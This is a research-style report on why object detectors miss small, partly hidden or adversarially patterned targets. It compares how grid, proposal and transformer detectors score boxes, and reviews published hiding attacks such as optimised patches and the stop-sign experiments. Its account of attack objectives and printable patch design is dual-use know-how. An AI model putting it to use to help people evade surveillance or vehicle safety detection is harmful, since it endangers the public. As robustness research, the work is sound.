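# How well object detectors find small or partly hidden targets that are trying to evade them

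## What does it mean to evade an object detector?

Object detection means finding chosen kinds of things, such as people, cars or knives, in an image and drawing a box around each one. Cities run detectors on street cameras, airports run them on X-ray images of luggage, and carmakers build them into vehicles. Researchers mostly test these systems on photographs in which nobody had a stake in the result. In evasion, someone wants the detector to miss a target that is in the image.

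### How a target comes to count as found

A detector outputs a rectangle (four numbers), a class such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object it marks. The raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects in the image, so two filters remove the excess. The confidence threshold discards every box that scores below a value the operator sets. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains.

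An invented example shows how these parts work together. A street camera delivers a frame of 640 × 480 pixels with three people in it. One stands near the camera and fills a box of 110 × 270 pixels. Another is far down the road, in a box of 12 × 30. The last stands behind a parked car: a box around the whole body would measure 40 × 100, but the car hides the lowest 40 rows. The detector outputs five boxes. Two of them lie on the near person, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and non-maximum suppression deletes the weaker one. (In a crowd the same step can do harm. When one person stands half behind another, two correct boxes may overlap so much that the software deletes one.)

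An evaluator scores the remaining four boxes by comparing them with boxes that human annotators drew. Fit is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the detector boxed only the visible part of the person behind the car, 40 × 60 pixels. The two boxes share 2,400 pixels and cover 4,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. Under the rule in the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), a prediction is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with the annotated box reaches a chosen value, typically 0.5. The evaluator starts with the most confident prediction and may match each annotated box only once, so a leftover duplicate counts as an error. An annotated box that remains unmatched is a false negative, or miss.

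| Where the box lies | Confidence | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near person | 0.95 | 0.87 | Found | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Litter bin | 0.70 | 0 | False alarm | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Person behind car | 0.55 | 0.60 | Found | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Distant person | 0.30 | 0.68 | Found | 3/4 | 3/3 |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of targets found. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.5, the system reports only the top three rows and misses the distant person, even though the detector had put a reasonable box around them. At 0.25, it reports all four rows, so recall is 100%.

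Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole table in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve traced by lowering the threshold. In the example, AP is the average of the precision at each row where a new person is detected: (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.81. Benchmark software smooths the curve and would give a slightly different figure. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

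COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages scores over ten IoU requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) describes this as the field's "gold standard". The four boxes above score about 0.43 by this average instead of 0.81, because the boxes on the two harder people fit loosely. The loose fit would hardly matter to a guard who wants to know whether someone is in the street.

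An error of a few pixels in a box's position also lowers IoU more for small targets. If a box of the right size is 4 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is still 0.93 with the near person but exactly 0.5 with the distant one. The ImageNet detection challenge (ILSVRC) allowed for this by lowering the IoU required for small boxes, to about 0.41 for a 12 × 30 pixel box.

This matching requires annotated boxes, which a deployed camera doesn't have. In the field, only the threshold and the duplicate filter apply, and a missed target gets no box.

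### Size and visible fraction

The COCO dataset sorts objects into three bands by area. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels (1,024), medium objects cover from there to 96 × 96 (9,216), and large objects cover more. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* reports that 41% of COCO's objects are small. The bands are still in common use, and *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, reports its results by them. COCO measures the area inside an object's outline rather than its bounding box, so a slim person in a 20 × 60 box (1,200 pixels) may still count as small.

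*USB* (2021), a benchmark for testing detectors across many scales, criticises the three bands as too coarse, since a "large" object may be 100 pixels across or 1,600. The small band has the same problem, which matters more for evasion. Targets of 30 × 30 pixels and 8 × 8 pixels both count as small, but the larger has about fourteen times as many pixels.

For partly covered targets, a useful measure is the visible fraction, the share of the target that nothing else covers. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), a dataset of pedestrians in city streets, computes it by dividing the area of a box around the visible part by the area of a box around the full body. The paper labels the result "occlusion ratio", but occlusion is one minus this value. The person behind the car has a visible fraction of 0.6.

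The visible fraction is a rough measure. Someone standing behind railings, with head, feet and both arms showing between the bars, has a visible box as large as the full one and so a visible fraction of 1. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) documents that occlusion levels are also defined differently across datasets. The KITTI driving benchmark asked annotators only for a verbal grade such as "semi-occluded", while EuroCity Persons has one band for 10–40% covered and another for 40–80%, so someone 40% covered falls on the border. The "heavy occlusion" band in CityPersons also varies between papers. The 2022 paper ends it at 75% covered, whereas *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019) uses a visible fraction of 20% to 65%, or up to 80% covered. Two papers' scores for "heavily occluded" people may therefore cover different ranges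 of occlusion.

The main score reported for CityPersons is usually calculated on the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. Of the three people in the example, only the near one falls in this subset.

### Three ways of going missing

A target can try to evade a detector by staying far from the camera, where it covers few pixels and gives the detector little information. The network that Zhang and colleagues began with describes an image in steps of 16 pixels, so a distant person 12 pixels wide is narrower than one step.

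An evader can avoid detection by standing behind a car, a wall, an umbrella or another person that hides too much of them. The detector's score stays low because the parts that would have raised it are covered.

A target can evade a detector by carrying a pattern that lowers the detector's score for it, even if it is large and in plain view. Attackers find such patterns by optimisation. In a well-known 2019 demonstration, a printed patch hid the person holding it from the detector. A pattern confined to a small area like this is called an adversarial patch. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) also describes patterns that wrap around a whole object, such as clothing or vehicle paint, and attacks that project light onto it.

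Only the computed pattern requires machine learning. Distance and cover have long worked against human lookouts, and the little evidence on real evaders suggests they prefer simple methods. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial system that recognises phishing webpages from their appearance. Among 4,600 pages on which the system was uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these with simple cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. This is only indirect evidence about object detectors, because webpages differ from street scenes, but it is a reason to take simple methods seriously.

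An evader can also combine the three. With the threshold at 0.5, a pattern has to lower the near person's score by 0.45 for the detector to miss them. For the person behind the car, it has to lower the score by only 0.05, because the car has already reduced it. But patterns may not always work better on small or covered targets. A patch on a distant person is only a few pixels wide, and the camera may not resolve the detail the patch needs to work. Measurements are needed to determine which of these effects is larger.

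### What the attacker knows

Hiding behind cover or staying at a distance requires no knowledge of the detector, but computing a pattern to evade it requires some knowledge of it, or at least a stand-in for it. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the detector's internal parameters to calculate how each change to the image would affect its score. Wang and colleagues rate this as the most efficient kind of attack. NIST acknowledges that it rests on very strong assumptions, but says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows about a defence and designs the attack around it.

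In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters. Some black-box methods send the model many images and learn from its outputs. For image classifiers, NIST reports that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. These methods are much more useful against an online service than against a camera on a pole, because a passer-by can't see the detector's scores.

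The attacker's remaining option is transfer, which means computing the pattern on one detector and hoping that it works on another. Transfer is never guaranteed, and success rates from white-box tests are a poor guide to whether it will work. But a transfer attack can be closer to a white-box attack than it looks, because many organisations start from published models and adjust them, and an attacker can download the same models. NIST links this practice to greater exposure.

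### Hiding, false alarms and wrong labels

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) separates hiding attacks, which make a target's box disappear, from appearing attacks, which make the detector report something that isn't there. An attack can also leave the box in place but change its label. *ODPure* (2026) uses the same three types for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the detector during training. Evasion instead changes what the camera captures, or the image before it reaches the detector, and leaves the detector itself unchanged.

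This report is about hiding, so wrong labels and false alarms matter only where they lead to a miss. A wrong label does so whenever the system acts on only one class. If the software sends alerts only for people and labels a person "dog", nobody gets an alert. False alarms can lead to a miss indirectly. An operator who tires of alerts about the litter bin may raise the confidence threshold to 0.75, which stops those alerts but also stops the alerts about the person behind the car.

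Researchers study evasion in four main settings:

- On street cameras the target is usually a person, and the attack sits on clothing or a carried object or, as in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), consists of faint changes to the video frames themselves.
- In overhead imagery from drones, aircraft and satellites, the targets are vehicles, ships or parked aircraft that may span only a few dozen pixels.
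- In baggage X-rays a prohibited item lies among other objects, and because X-rays pass through all of them, the cover is overlapping clutter.
- In driving, where *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks that alter the look of vehicles or of the road, the person whom the car fails to detect may have no wish to be missed.

### Why a miss costs more than the average error

When a detector raises a false alarm, an operator looks, sees a litter bin and moves on. A miss gives the operator nothing to look at, so nobody corrects or counts it. In the phishing study, for example, analysts could find those 100 pages because the system had flagged them as uncertain, but the pages they reviewed did not include any that the system had confidently passed as harmless.

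Using an average also assumes that targets appear regardless of the detector's weaknesses. At 95% recall, an ordinary passer-by has a one-in-twenty chance of being missed. An evader who knows which conditions cause misses can seek them out, which makes the average almost irrelevant to their chance of being detected.

An attack can hide a person from the detector without changing AP. Suppose a pattern lowers the detector's score for the person behind the car from 0.55 to 0.40. The order of the four boxes does not change, so AP stays at 0.81. But with the threshold at 0.5, the detector no longer reports that person, and recall falls from two thirds to one third.

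An operator who fears misses can lower the confidence threshold. If a miss does harm *m*, a false alarm does harm *f*, and a confidence of *p* means the box is correct with probability *p*, then reporting every box with *p* above *f* / (*f* + *m*) minimizes the expected harm. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.05.

In practice this runs into two obstacles. The first is that a hiding attack breaks the link between confidence and probability that the rule depends on. The second is the number of false alarms. Pedestrian benchmarks commonly report the miss rate (one minus recall) averaged over a range of 0.01 to 1 false alarms per image. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so even 0.01 false alarms per image means 900 false boxes an hour. Many of those would be repeat detections of the same object, such as a litter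 bin, and software that follows objects from frame to frame can merge them. Video also helps against evaders, since a person missed in one frame may be detected in the next. It helps less when the cause of the miss persists between frames, as a patterned coat does.

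## How do the main kinds of detector decide that something is there?

A detector reports a target only if a box on it scores above the confidence threshold. Grid detectors, such as YOLO and SSD, predict boxes and scores directly at fixed positions across the image. Proposal detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out candidate regions and then classify each one. Detection transformers, such as DETR, predict a set of objects from learned queries that attend to the whole image. All three designs remain in use. *Label-free cell counting and viability prediction with brightfield imaging and deep learning* (2026) applies one of each (YOLO26, Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR) to finding cells in microscope images.

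This section compares the main kinds of detector using the same example, a person who fills a 16 × 48 pixel box in a 640 × 640 image. The box covers 768 pixels, about 0.2% of the image, so the person counts as a small target.

### From pixels to features

Every detector begins with a backbone, a network that combines each pixel with its neighbours, layer after layer, while lowering the resolution. The output is a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the part of the image around it. The stride is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells, so at stride 8 a 640 × 640 image becomes an 80 × 80 grid.

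Deeper layers have larger strides, so each of their cells summarises a wider area and carries more information about what an object is but less about exactly where it is. A feature pyramid combines deep and shallow layers to get both kinds of information. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) enlarges a coarse map to twice its size, merges it with a finer map from earlier in the network, and repeats the step to get an even finer grid.

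A cell's numbers also depend on pixels well outside the cell. Something beside the target, such as a parked car, can therefore raise or lower the target's score without covering any of it.

### Grid detectors

Recent YOLO versions make predictions on three grids, with strides of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. On a 640 × 640 image this gives 80² + 40² + 20² = 8,400 positions.

| Stride | Grid | Target's size in cells | Cell centres inside the target's box |
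|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 × 80 | 2 × 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 40 × 40 | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| 32 | 20 × 20 | 0.5 × 1.5 | 0, 1 or 2, depending on where the target stands |

The target contains at most 17 of the 8,400 cell centres. The near person in the earlier street scene, at 110 × 270 pixels, would contain more than 400 at stride 8 alone.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of a current version as four numbers for a box and one score per class at each position. With COCO's 80 classes, that makes 84 numbers per position. For each class, the network computes an unbounded number *z*, which the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts to a confidence score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 becomes 0.5, and a *z* of −1.1 becomes 0.25. The online demonstration by Ultralytics, which develops YOLO26, uses 0.25 as its confidence threshold.

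Suppose a detector scores "person" above 0.25 at eight positions on or near the target, and the best score is 0.62. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with 0.62 and deletes the other seven as duplicates. A hiding attack has to push all eight scores below 0.25, because if it lowers only the best one, the software keeps the runner-up. But the eight positions are close together and draw on many of the same pixels, so a change that lowers one score tends to lower the others.

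Several positions respond to one person because YOLO26's training software selects up to ten positions for each annotated object, all with centres inside the object's box, and adjusts the network to score high at them. It adjusts the network to score low at positions without an object.

### From YOLOv2 and SSD to YOLO26

Many attack studies used older grid detectors, which calculate the score differently. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced YOLOv2, which predicts on a single grid at stride 32. On a 640 × 640 image, the grid would have 400 cells, and the target's area would equal three quarters of one cell. Each cell has five anchors, preset box shapes that the network adjusts to fit an object.

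YOLOv2 gives every box an objectness score as well as class probabilities. Objectness estimates the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the box's IoU with that object. The class probabilities are conditional on an object being present, so the confidence for "person" is objectness multiplied by the person probability. An objectness of 0.8 and a person probability of 0.9 give a confidence of 0.72. If objectness falls to 0.2, confidence falls to 0.18, even though the person probability is still 0.9.

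YOLOv3 kept the objectness score but added two finer grids, with three anchors per cell on each grid. At 640 × 640 it predicts 25,200 boxes. One of its nine anchors measures 16 × 30 pixels. If this anchor is centred on a 16 × 48 pixel target, their IoU is 480 / 768, or 0.625. The network then only has to stretch the anchor's height, which it does by predicting an exponent of 0.47, because 30 × e^0.47 is 48. On COCO, AP for small objects rose from 5.0 with YOLOv2 to 18.3 with YOLOv3, although Redmon and Farhadi had also replaced the backbone.

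*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) came before both and already used several grids, with a set of "default boxes" at each location that work like anchors. The standard version takes a 300 × 300 image and produces 8,732 boxes, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018). Shrinking the 640-pixel image to that size would reduce the target to 7.5 × 22.5 pixels.

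SSD treats "background" as one more class instead of computing a separate objectness score. A softmax function makes the scores of all classes add up to one, so a rise in the background score can lower the person score. If the raw values are 2 for person, 1 for background, and negligible for everything else, the person score is 0.73. Raising only the background value to 4 reduces the person score to 0.12.

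Current YOLO versions, such as YOLO11 and YOLO26, no longer use anchors or objectness. They predict one box directly at each position and use the class score as the confidence. Results from attacks that lower objectness in YOLOv2 or YOLOv3 therefore don't carry over exactly to these newer detectors, where an attack must lower the person score instead.

YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, differs from YOLO11 in smaller ways. It predicts the distance to each side of a box as a single number, while YOLO11 predicts a distribution over 16 values. Its training also guarantees a positive example for objects so narrow that they contain no cell centre, but the target here is wide enough not to need this.

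YOLO26's most important change for evasion is its second set of outputs. The outputs described so far come from what Jocher and colleagues call the one-to-many head, because several positions can predict the same object. The second set comes from a one-to-one head, which is trained to produce a single box per object. It returns at most 300 boxes and needs no non-maximum suppression. Jocher and colleagues describe this head as the default, but according to its documentation, Ultralytics now uses the one-to-many head by default because it is slightly more accurate (57.5 against 56.9 mAP on COCO for the largest model). Reports of YOLO26 tests should therefore state which head was used.

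The one-to-one head might be easier to evade. Its training rewards one position for each object and discourages duplicates, so if an attack lowers the score at that position, there may be no other high-scoring position to replace it. This is a conjecture based on the training rule, and only attacks on both heads of the same model could settle it.

### Proposal detectors

*Fast R-CNN* (2015) presented a network that classifies candidate regions supplied by a separate algorithm. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) moved the search for candidates into the network, and its design became the standard proposal detector.

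The region proposal network finds candidates using the backbone's feature map, which at stride 16 has 40 × 40 cells for this image. The original design uses nine anchors per cell, which gives 14,400 anchors. The network gives each anchor an objectness score and adjusts its coordinates (*A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*, 2026). It doesn't assign classes at this stage, so a person, a dog and a litter bin should all score high. This makes it much like a grid detector with "object" as its only class.

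In training, an anchor counts as a positive example if its IoU with an annotated object is at least 0.7, and as a negative example if its IoU with every object is below 0.3. Anchors in between don't contribute to training. Redmon and Farhadi tried a similar rule for YOLOv3 but could not get good results.

The software then ranks the adjusted boxes by objectness, removes those that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one, and keeps a fixed number. If it keeps 1,000, a target with an objectness of only 0.1 is still kept when fewer than 1,000 other boxes score higher, which is likely in an empty street and less likely in a crowded market.

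For each remaining proposal, the software resamples the matching part of the feature map to a fixed size, typically 7 × 7 cells. This step, called region pooling, lets one classifier handle regions of every shape, but it can't add detail. At stride 16 the target covers 1 × 3 cells, so the 49 pooled cells hold little more than stretched copies of those three. Versions of Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid can take small regions from a finer grid.

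A second classifier then scores each pooled region for every class and for background, and adjusts the box again. Finally, the detector applies a confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression, as a grid detector does.

A proposal detector can't recover a target that it drops at the first stage, unless a surviving proposal overlaps the target enough for the second stage to shift it into place. If a pattern lowers the objectness of every proposal on a person, the best of them might rank 1,050th and be discarded. The second classifier then never receives the person's features, even if it would have scored them at 0.95. With a grid detector, lowering the confidence threshold may bring the box back, but here it can't, because there is no box left to report.

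The chance that a two-stage detector finds a target is the chance that the first stage proposes a region for it, multiplied by the chance that the second stage then accepts that region. If those chances are 95% and 90%, the detector finds 85.5% of targets, and improving the second stage alone cannot raise that above 95%.

Running a classifier on every proposal also takes time. Liu and colleagues reported that, on 2015 hardware, Faster R-CNN processed 7 frames per second and SSD processed 59, with similar accuracy on the PASCAL VOC benchmark. This difference helps explain why many cameras with modest processors run grid detectors.

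### Detection transformers

DETR (2020) uses neither anchors nor proposals. It starts from a feature map at stride 32, which divides the image into 400 positions, and the target overlaps between two and six of them. An encoder exchanges information among all 400 positions, and a decoder then applies 100 queries. Each query is a list of numbers set during training and can detect one object.

A query collects information through attention. The network computes a match value between the query and every position in the image, and a softmax turns these values into weights that add up to one. The query then receives the weighted average of the features at all positions. After several rounds of this, small output networks convert the query into a box and class scores, including one for "no object".

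Because the weights add up to one, the target's share depends on the rest of the image. Suppose four positions on the target have a match value of 5 and the other 396 positions have a value of 0. The target then receives 60% of the weight. If something elsewhere in the scene raises four of the other positions to 7, the target's share falls to 11%, even though no pixel on the target has changed. DETR computes many such sets of weights in parallel and in sequence, so the effect on the final score is less direct, but a grid detector has no step that divides a fixed total weight among distant positions.

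Training pairs queries with annotated objects one to one. The software gives every possible pair an error score based on class and position, then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total. Suppose query A scores 0.2 on the person and 0.3 on a nearby car, while query B scores 0.4 on the person and 0.9 on the car. Although A fits the person better than B does, the software pairs A with the car and B with the person, because that totals 0.7 rather than 1.1. Training then pushes B towards reporting the person and every unpaired query towards "no object". Since each object should end up with one box, DETR needs no non-maximum suppression. Like YOLO26's one-to-one head, it may also lack a second-best box for an object.

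Later models combine features of these designs. Jocher and colleagues point out that Deformable DETR, whose queries attend to a few sampled points instead of every position, has a variant that starts its queries from the highest-scoring candidate boxes. That variant ranks candidates and discards the low-scoring ones, much as a proposal detector does.

### Detectors guided by language

The detectors above detect only a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes the class names as text when it runs, so an operator can type "person with umbrella" without retraining it. A text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, the detector produces a vector for each region, and the score depends on how well the region's vector matches the phrase's.

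YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, compares image regions with a text phrase at the same grid positions YOLO26 uses. It takes the inner product of the region's vector and the phrase's vector, multiplies it by a learned scale, adds a learned offset, and applies the sigmoid to get a confidence. The offset starts at −10, so before training, a region that doesn't match the phrase at all has a confidence of about 0.00005. Grounding DINO also compares regions with phrases, but it uses a detection transformer and combines the text with the image features earlier.

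The wording of the prompt affects the score, because "person" and "pedestrian" have different vectors. Two operators using the same detector and image may therefore get different confidence scores for the same target if they word the prompt differently. The results of a robustness test on one phrase may not hold for another.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can output a box as a string of numbers. Some use coordinates from 0 to 1,000, so for a person whose box has corners at pixels (320, 240) and (336, 288) in a 640-by-640 image, the output would be "person" followed by 500, 375, 525, 450. The model generates this text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image and the text generated so far. The model misses a target if it ends its list or moves on to another object before generating the target's coordinates. The text normally includes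 no confidence score, so the operator has no threshold to lower, and a tester can't plot a precision-recall curve without extra information from the model.

### Which quantities an attack has to suppress

| Detector | What has to fall for the box to disappear |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | Objectness or the class probability, for every box on the target |
| SSD | The class score relative to background, for every default box on the target |
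| YOLO11, and YOLO26's one-to-many head | The class score at every position that boxes the target |
| YOLO26's one-to-one head | The class score at the position that answers for the target, and at any back-up |
| Faster R-CNN | The objectness rank of every proposal on the target, or the second-stage class score of every proposal that survives |
| DETR | The class score relative to "no object", for every query that boxes the target |
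| Open-vocabulary detectors | The match between region and phrase, at every position or query that boxes the target |
| Vision-language models | The probability of generating the target's coordinates |

A detector can also fail to mark a target that it scored highly. For example, non-maximum suppression can delete the box of someone half hidden behind another person because the two boxes overlap. If an attack shifts a box until its overlap (IoU) with the true box falls below 0.5, an evaluator records a miss, even though the box still appears on the operator's screen.

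### Would a second stage help or hurt?

A second stage could help or hurt a detector facing an evader. It could help because the region proposal network only has to rank the target among the best 1,000 candidates, whereas a grid detector has to score it above the threshold in its only attempt. Several overlapping proposals may get through, and the evader's pattern then has to keep the second-stage score of each one low. The second stage can also correct a badly placed box. These advantages may be smaller for a small or half-hidden target, whose objectness score could be low before any attack.

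Having two stages could make a detector easier to evade, because the target has to pass both and an attack needs to defeat only one. The size of the effect depends on whether the stages fail on the same targets. Suppose that, under attack, each stage would pass 70% of targets. Then 49% would pass both stages if the failures were independent, and 70% would if both stages failed on exactly the same targets. The result should lie between these figures, since both stages use features from one backbone and a pattern that disrupts those features probably affects both.

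The hypothesis is that the lenient cut matters more, so a proposal detector misses fewer attacked targets than a grid detector at the same rate of false alarms. A fair test would give both detectors the same backbone and training data. It would also record whether any surviving proposal covered each target the proposal detector missed, to show whether the target was lost at the second classifier or earlier, at the cut.

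## How does an attack make a detector miss an object?

To compute a pattern that hides a target, an attacker has to express that goal as a single number that software can lower step by step.

### The hiding objective

Let *x* be the original image, *δ* a change to it, and *S* the set of changes the attacker is able to make, such as any pattern that fits on a sheet of cardboard. Let *B*(*x* + *δ*) be the boxes that match the target in the changed image, before any threshold applies, and let *s*(*b*) be the confidence of box *b*. The attacker looks for the change that achieves

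min over *δ* ∈ *S* of ( max over *b* ∈ *B*(*x* + *δ*) of *s*(*b*) )

The inner maximum is the highest score of any box left on the target, since one remaining box is enough to mark it. The outer minimum is the lowest value that any permitted change can give this score. If that value is below the confidence threshold, the detector misses the target under that change.

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker with white-box access can search for *δ* by reversing the training process. The attacker adjusts the image while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas training adjusts the parameters on fixed images until the network's errors are small.

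Published attacks use several versions of the objective. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, use it almost unchanged. On YOLOv2, they minimise the highest "stop sign" probability in any of 1,805 boxes, five in each of 361 grid cells. Chow and colleagues instead define the correct answer as an empty scene and reduce the detector's error against it. A later paper from the same group, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), narrows this to the objectness part of the error, which largely decides whether the detector reports an object. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, add up the scores of many proposals instead of taking the highest. At each step they drop the proposals that the network already gets wrong, because a sum can waste effort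 on them.

### Why a detector is harder to attack than a classifier

An attacker has only one output to change in a classifier, which gives one answer for a whole image, whereas a detector gives an answer for every candidate box. Xie and colleagues point out that an image with *K* pixels has on the order of *K*² possible boxes, because two opposite corners define a box.

In a proposal detector, altering the image also changes the candidate boxes, or proposals, and the second stage may classify the new ones correctly even if the attack defeated all the old ones. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked about 3,000 proposals per image instead of about 300, so most boxes the detector might propose next were only a few pixels away from one already attacked. The attack grew stronger as the number of proposals rose.

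Variation in an object's position and size also makes a detector harder to attack. A classifier usually receives a picture in which the object is centred and fills much of the frame, but a detector has to find objects anywhere and at many sizes. When a sign moves across the image, different grid cells become responsible for detecting it. Eykholt and colleagues found that their first patterns stopped working once the sign moved from its original position.

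A detector is still vulnerable to an attacker who can alter the image file directly. Its overlapping boxes share many of the same pixels, so changing those pixels can affect several boxes at once. Attacks on digital images have brought detection close to zero in experiments.

### Small changes to every pixel

One family of attacks can change every pixel, but only slightly. These bounded perturbations change no pixel value by more than a limit *ε*, written ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*. Chow and colleagues set *ε* to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. People can hardly see changes this small.

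Xie and colleagues' attack, dense adversary generation, reduced the mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL VOC benchmark from 69.14% to 5.92%. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbations, the mAP was 68.68%, so changes of that size did little damage without the attack's arrangement. However, the attack assigned each proposal a randomly chosen wrong class, so much of the drop could come from objects that were still boxed but wrongly labeled.

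Chow and colleagues tested hiding more directly with a vanishing attack, which reduced YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 83.43% to 0.31%. SSD's mAP fell from about 78% to 5.58% with 300-pixel input and from about 80% to 9.90% with 512-pixel input. But mAP alone can't establish that objects vanished, because another attack in the same study, which filled images with false boxes, also reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 1.41%. Recall at a fixed threshold would distinguish missed objects from false boxes.

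These attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Chow and colleagues also made universal perturbations, each a single pattern that can be added to any image. These reduced mAP to 14.16% for YOLOv3 and to 31.80% and 46.17% for the two SSD versions. Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it needs no access to the detector during use. But they computed a separate perturbation for each detector, so these figures don't measure transfer from one detector to another.

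To use a bounded perturbation, an attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the detector. Someone standing in a street can't add a faint pattern to the sky and the buildings behind them, so for most evaders these results are better read as a worst case for the detector than as a practical method.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

A patch attack limits where pixels may change instead of how much each one may change. The attacker can use any colours inside a small area but changes nothing outside it. This suits an attacker who can carry or wear something but can't edit the image file.

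A patch that lowers the detector's score in a digital image may fail once it is printed and placed in front of a camera. Researchers therefore minimise a weighted sum of the detector's score and penalties for patterns that printing or the camera would probably distort.

- The printability term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, since a pattern that depends on such a colour would come out different on paper.
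- The smoothness term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Cameras tend to blur such detail away, and Eykholt and colleagues found that pixelated patterns lost their effect sooner as the camera moved back.
- Random transformations replace the score in one image with an average over many simulated views, in which the pattern is turned, resized, brightened or darkened. They favour patterns that work across a range of conditions over ones that work perfectly in a single picture.

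Each term rules out some patterns that would have lowered the score further in a digital test. A printed patch is therefore likely to succeed less often than the same patch pasted into photographs.

### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a physical object could be made to evade a detector. They argued mostly about stop signs, which are flat, look much the same everywhere and matter to self-driving cars. In July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, by Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois, described printed adversarial stop signs that failed to fool YOLO. Soon afterwards, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues presented real signs, altered with posters or stickers, that a neural network misclassified from a range of distances and angles.

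That network was a classifier, though, and the researchers had cropped each sign out of the picture and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's photographs and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the real ones.

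Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had made the attack look stronger than it was. Close cropping shows the sign at the same size and position every time, so the pattern doesn't have to work at different scales. A detector's boxes fit loosely, so the pattern's position inside the box varies, and a detector also uses the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that evaded a detector, not that detectors were immune.

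In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry computed three patterns for stop signs and tested them on Faster R-CNN (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). When they pasted the patterns digitally into video frames, the detector found the sign in only 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. They then printed the patterns, fixed them to a real sign and drove past. The detector found the signs with the first two patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, against 58% and 48% for a plain sign nearby. Only the third pattern, the most extreme, clearly reduced detection. The detector found that sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%) and the plain one in 151 of 205 (74%).

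The plain sign measured 20 inches across and the altered ones 30. A larger sign should be easier to detect, so the comparison probably understates how well all three attacks worked. Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to a small part of the sign, but this worked only occasionally.

Other researchers had more success with stickers. The same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported stickers that made YOLO miss or mislabel a sign and also worked on Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues published larger tests in 2018. They used YOLOv2 to compute posters and stickers, filmed the altered signs while approaching from 30 feet away, and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attacks transferred.

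| Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The tables in that study give no miss rate for an unaltered sign, which matters most for the bottom row. Without that control, nobody can say how much of the 40.2% and 18.9% came from the pattern. Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that Faster R-CNN missed a plain sign in 26% to 52% of frames, but their videos included more distant views, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The Faster R-CNN software also used a threshold of 0.8, which makes misses more likely with or without an attack.

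A later experiment, *NaturalAE* (2020), tested printed attack signs against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, with a plain sign as a control. The attacks succeeded in up to 73.33% of attempts indoors and 80.00% outdoors, while the plain sign caused no failures in 45 indoor and 45 outdoor attempts. The study counts both misses and wrong labels as successes, so the rate for hiding alone may be lower.

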